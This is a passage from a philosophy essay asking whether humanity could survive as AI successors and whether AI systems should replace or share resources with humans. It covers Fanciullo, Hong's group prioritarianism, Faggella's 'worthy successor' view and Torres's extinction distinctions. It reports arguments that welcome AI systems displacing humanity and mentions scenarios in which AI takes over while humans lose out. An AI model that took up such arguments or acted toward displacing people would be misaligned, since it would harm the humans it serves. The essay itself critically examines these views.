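Frick gives persistence a larger role. He contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that more happy lives are better than fewer, and the other is that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake. He compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and holds that the appropriate response to such things is to want to keep them in existence.

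The two reasons have different implications for replacement. If only happy lives count, replacing eight billion happy people with as many equally happy AI systems loses nothing, provided that nobody suffers in the process. If humanity has final value, something may be lost, just as the death of a language is a loss even if its last speakers' children are happy speaking another.

On Frick's view, humanity has to persist for this value to be preserved, but persistence isn't enough. If somebody whitewashed the Sistine Chapel's ceiling, it would still be the same ceiling, but what we value about it would be gone. So even if humanity persisted as AI, a follower of Frick would have to ask whether it still had what made it worth preserving.

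Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, rejects this kind of view, along with any other theory that adds a value beyond the welfare of future lives. Besides Frick's theory, he considers Samuel Scheffler's, on which the value of humanity gives us a reason to extend the chain of generations. He also considers Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard's, on which we would wrong past people who sacrificed for future generations if those generations never existed.

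A simplified version of Fanciullo's argument uses 1,000 future lives, each either barely worth living (scored +1) or barely not worth living (scored −1). If all 1,000 score −1, he expects nearly everyone to prefer extinction. If all score +1, survival is better. Changing one life at a time turns the first future into the second, so at some point survival becomes better than extinction. If only welfare counts, this happens once more than 500 lives are worth living. If humanity's survival is worth a further 300 units, it happens once more than 350 are. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose 300 over 100 or 302.

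Fanciullo considers two replies. A defender could say that humanity has its extra value only if total welfare isn't negative. The extra value would then tip the balance against extinction only when good and bad lives exactly cancelled out, which makes it look trivial. Or the defender could say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Parfit called this imprecise equality. For example, Einstein and Bach may be imprecisely equal as geniuses, because one more paper by Einstein wouldn't have made him the greater genius. Fanciullo answers that we would then need to know where imprecise equality ends and survival becomes worse than extinction, which is just as hard.

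He admits that none of this proves the extra value unreal, because it might have a weight that we don't know. His complaint also applies to many values that people are right to take seriously. For example, nobody can say exactly how many jobs would justify flooding a beautiful valley. Even a theory that counts only welfare needs a line between lives that are barely worth living and lives that fall just short, and this line is no easier to find.

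The charge of triviality also depends on comparing survival with extinction. In Case 3, the alternative to a human future is a future full of AI systems. If each future has a total welfare of +500, they are equally good on a theory that counts only welfare. But if the survival of human beings adds 300 units, even if only when their welfare isn't negative, the human future is better, and would be even if the AI systems' total were +700. So a value that almost never matters in Fanciullo's comparison could matter a great deal in this one, although its size would still be uncertain.

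### The case for AI successors

Some people think that AI successors could preserve most of what is valuable about humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) defend the most cautious version of this view in *Human Extinction and AI*. They believe that humans collectively have intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. If climate change or incurable viruses were slowly making extinction unavoidable, they think people should pass on as much of that value as possible. They don't propose replacing a healthy population.

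Lavazza and Vilaça take their model for this from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot can learn to take her dying daughter's place. Each robot successor would study one person's voice, habits and affections, and receive that person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. Since there probably wouldn't be billions of robots, somebody would have to choose whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting an algorithm choose the characteristics.

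They expect that such robots probably wouldn't be conscious as we are, and accept that non-sentient successors would preserve only part of humanity's value. But the robots might still act well, and they might restart life from chemicals or speed up its evolution until sentient beings existed again. This is a reasonable argument for building successors when the alternative is an empty planet, but it doesn't support ending human life.

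Others would welcome replacement even if humanity could survive. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium for people with such views, which she attended in New York in September 2025. Its organizer, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. If AI systems could carry it further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, he thinks we should let them. He calls such an AI system a "worthy successor".

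A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept humanity's disappearance because AI systems have learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Faggella values consciousness, whoever has it, so his argument doesn't require AI systems to be humanity. Like Parfit, he thinks something other than identity matters. But Parfit's conclusion doesn't support Faggella's, since someone can agree that identity is unimportant and still care most about human families and friendships. The argument also fails if the successors aren't conscious, because consciousness would then end with us. And creating conscious AI systems wouldn't by itself end human consciousness,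 so Faggella has at most given a reason to create them, not a reason for human beings to make way for them.

The researcher's argument is weaker still. Jane Austen's novels have passed on much of her thinking for two centuries, but that doesn't make up for her death at 41.

The case for replacing people with AI systems, rather than just creating such systems, needs a further premise, which the philosopher Derek Shiller supplies. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes his argument that resources are finite and that we might do more good by spending them on artificial creatures with better lives instead of on human beings. Once that is true, Shiller thinks, the kind choice is for our children to be artificial.

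### Dividing resources between humans and AI systems

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to resist this conclusion by appealing only to welfare. He assumes that AI systems can have well-being, though he considers this an open question, and that the resources for one happy human life could support ten AI systems, each with 100 times as much well-being. Replacing one human life worth 1 unit of well-being could then produce AI lives worth 1,000 units in total.

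On most theories of welfare, this exchange is an improvement because it raises both total and average well-being. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, would also favor it. A typical prioritarian adds up the square roots of everyone's well-being, so the human contributes √1 = 1, and the ten AI systems contribute 10 × √100 = 100. If we repeat the exchange until every human has been replaced, each step looks like an improvement, so these theories imply that the best world has no human beings in it.

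Hong's solution is to give priority to worse-off groups as well as worse-off individuals. He adds up the well-being within each group, applies a function such as the square root to each group's total, and then adds the results. Suppose humanity gets x percent of all resources and AI systems get y percent, and each percentage point produces 1 unit of well-being for humans or 1,000 for AI systems. The value of the outcome is then:

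√x + √(1,000y), where x + y = 100

| Humanity's share | Human well-being | AI well-being | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100,000 | 316.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 99,900 | 316.39 |
| 1% | 1 | 99,000 | 315.64 |
| 50% | 50 | 50,000 | 230.68 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The best division gives humanity about 0.1 percent. Hong points out that this could still be an enormous amount, since the total is all the universe's resources. But the defense of humanity is very weak. Leaving people with nothing lowers the value by only about 0.05 percent, and giving them any share above roughly 0.4 percent is worse than giving them nothing.

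Hong also mentions replacing the square root with the natural logarithm, which divides resources about equally. The logarithm of 1,000y is the logarithm of 1,000 plus the logarithm of y, so the AI systems' efficiency only adds a constant, which doesn't change the best division. Humanity would get half even if AI systems were a million times more efficient. As humanity's share approached zero, the value would fall without limit, so no benefit to AI systems could justify leaving people with nothing. Humanity's share therefore depends heavily on the choice of function, and Hong doesn't argue that one of them is correct. If Fanciullo is right that there is no principled way to weight an extra value for humanity, this theory has much the same problem.

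The theory also assumes that humans and AI systems are two groups and that the boundary between them is morally relevant. If they form one group, only the total counts, and all the resources should go to AI systems. If each individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, which gives the same result. Hong suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a boundary is relevant if it helps to explain large differences in well-being, as race and gender sometimes do. The boundary between humans and highly efficient AI systems would easily meet this standard.

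Proof that humanity had persisted with AI members could therefore be bad for its human members, if it persuaded people to treat everyone as one group. Hong could answer that there can be relevant groups within humanity. But there might also be many relevant groups of AI systems. If there were nine, the logarithm would give each of them the same share as humanity, whose share would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent.

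Hong wants to discourage people from creating new groups, so he holds that worlds with different groups are incomparable, which means that adding a group never makes the world better. He accepts the awkward result that creating a group by oppressing some people wouldn't make the world worse either. He doesn't offer a full theory of which groups count, and thinks our judgments about fair divisions must guide one. This is a sensible way to build a theory, but it means the theory can't persuade someone like Shiller, who doesn't share the judgment that human beings should keep a share.

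### Extinction with successors and without

Torres thinks that people who welcome AI successors often conceal what they are proposing. Terminal extinction happens if our species dies out, while final extinction happens if it dies out and leaves no successors. Case 3 is terminal but not final extinction. Someone who counts successors as part of "humanity" can sincerely campaign against human extinction while being indifferent to, or even favoring, the end of *Homo sapiens*, and listeners may not notice. Torres calls this view pro-extinctionism.

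The distinction is useful, and anyone who says that humanity could survive as AI should say which kind of extinction they mean to rule out. "Pro-extinctionism" is a less useful label, because it covers both people who want our species to end and people who merely wouldn't mind. Lavazza and Vilaça belong to neither group. They would create successors only because they think the end of our species would be a terrible loss. Showing that Case 3 is terminal extinction doesn't show what is bad about it. Faggella could agree that it is terminal extinction and still say that the future would be better.

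Samuel answers him that value is always value to someone, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. This is more than her reply needs, and it may not help, because conscious AI systems would presumably be valuable to themselves too, and there could be many more of them. A simpler reply is that people may reasonably be partial to human beings. Parents can admit that a neighbor's child is kinder and cleverer than their own and still refuse to swap the two. Hong notes that philosophers including G. A. Cohen have defended a similar reason to keep valuable things when we could replace them with better ones.

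In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for opposing a future that belonged to digital minds. The accusation would be fair if Musk's only reason was that the minds weren't human, for the reason Sauchelli gives against appeals to kinship. But the parents refuse because of their relationship with their child, not because they think less of the neighbor's. People have relationships like this with those alive now, and perhaps with the next few generations. It is harder to claim one with humans who might live a million years from now. Partiality is therefore a good reason not to let AI systems displace people who exist or soon will, and a weaker reason to insist that the distant future must be human. It also doesn't justify mistreating AI systems that can suffer.

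### When the group and its members fare differently

People's stake in their own lives differs from their stake in a group's survival. Parfit was unsure whether England survived the Norman Conquest, but even if it did, this was no help to the lords who lost their land. By 1086 Normans and their allies held most of the land, and very few English lords still had large estates. Something similar could happen to humanity. If people accept AI systems as members of humanity, it could succeed by every measure, becoming richer, more learned and more numerous, while its human members lose out as they do in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario.

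A group can also end without harming its members. In August 1990, East Germany's freely elected parliament voted by 294 to 62 to join West Germany. The state ceased to exist that October, but its citizens lived on, and many of them had wanted unification. Humanity could end in a comparable way if everyone now alive had a long and happy life and freely chose not to have children.

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Someone who objects only to the suffering and early deaths in the process would find nothing wrong with this peaceful ending. Frick could say that the world had lost something valuable for its own sake. Parfit thought extinction would be far worse than a war that killed 99 percent of people, because extinction would prevent all the good lives still to come. Even if AI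 systems took over afterwards and everyone agreed that they were humanity, the last human beings would have lived exactly the same lives.
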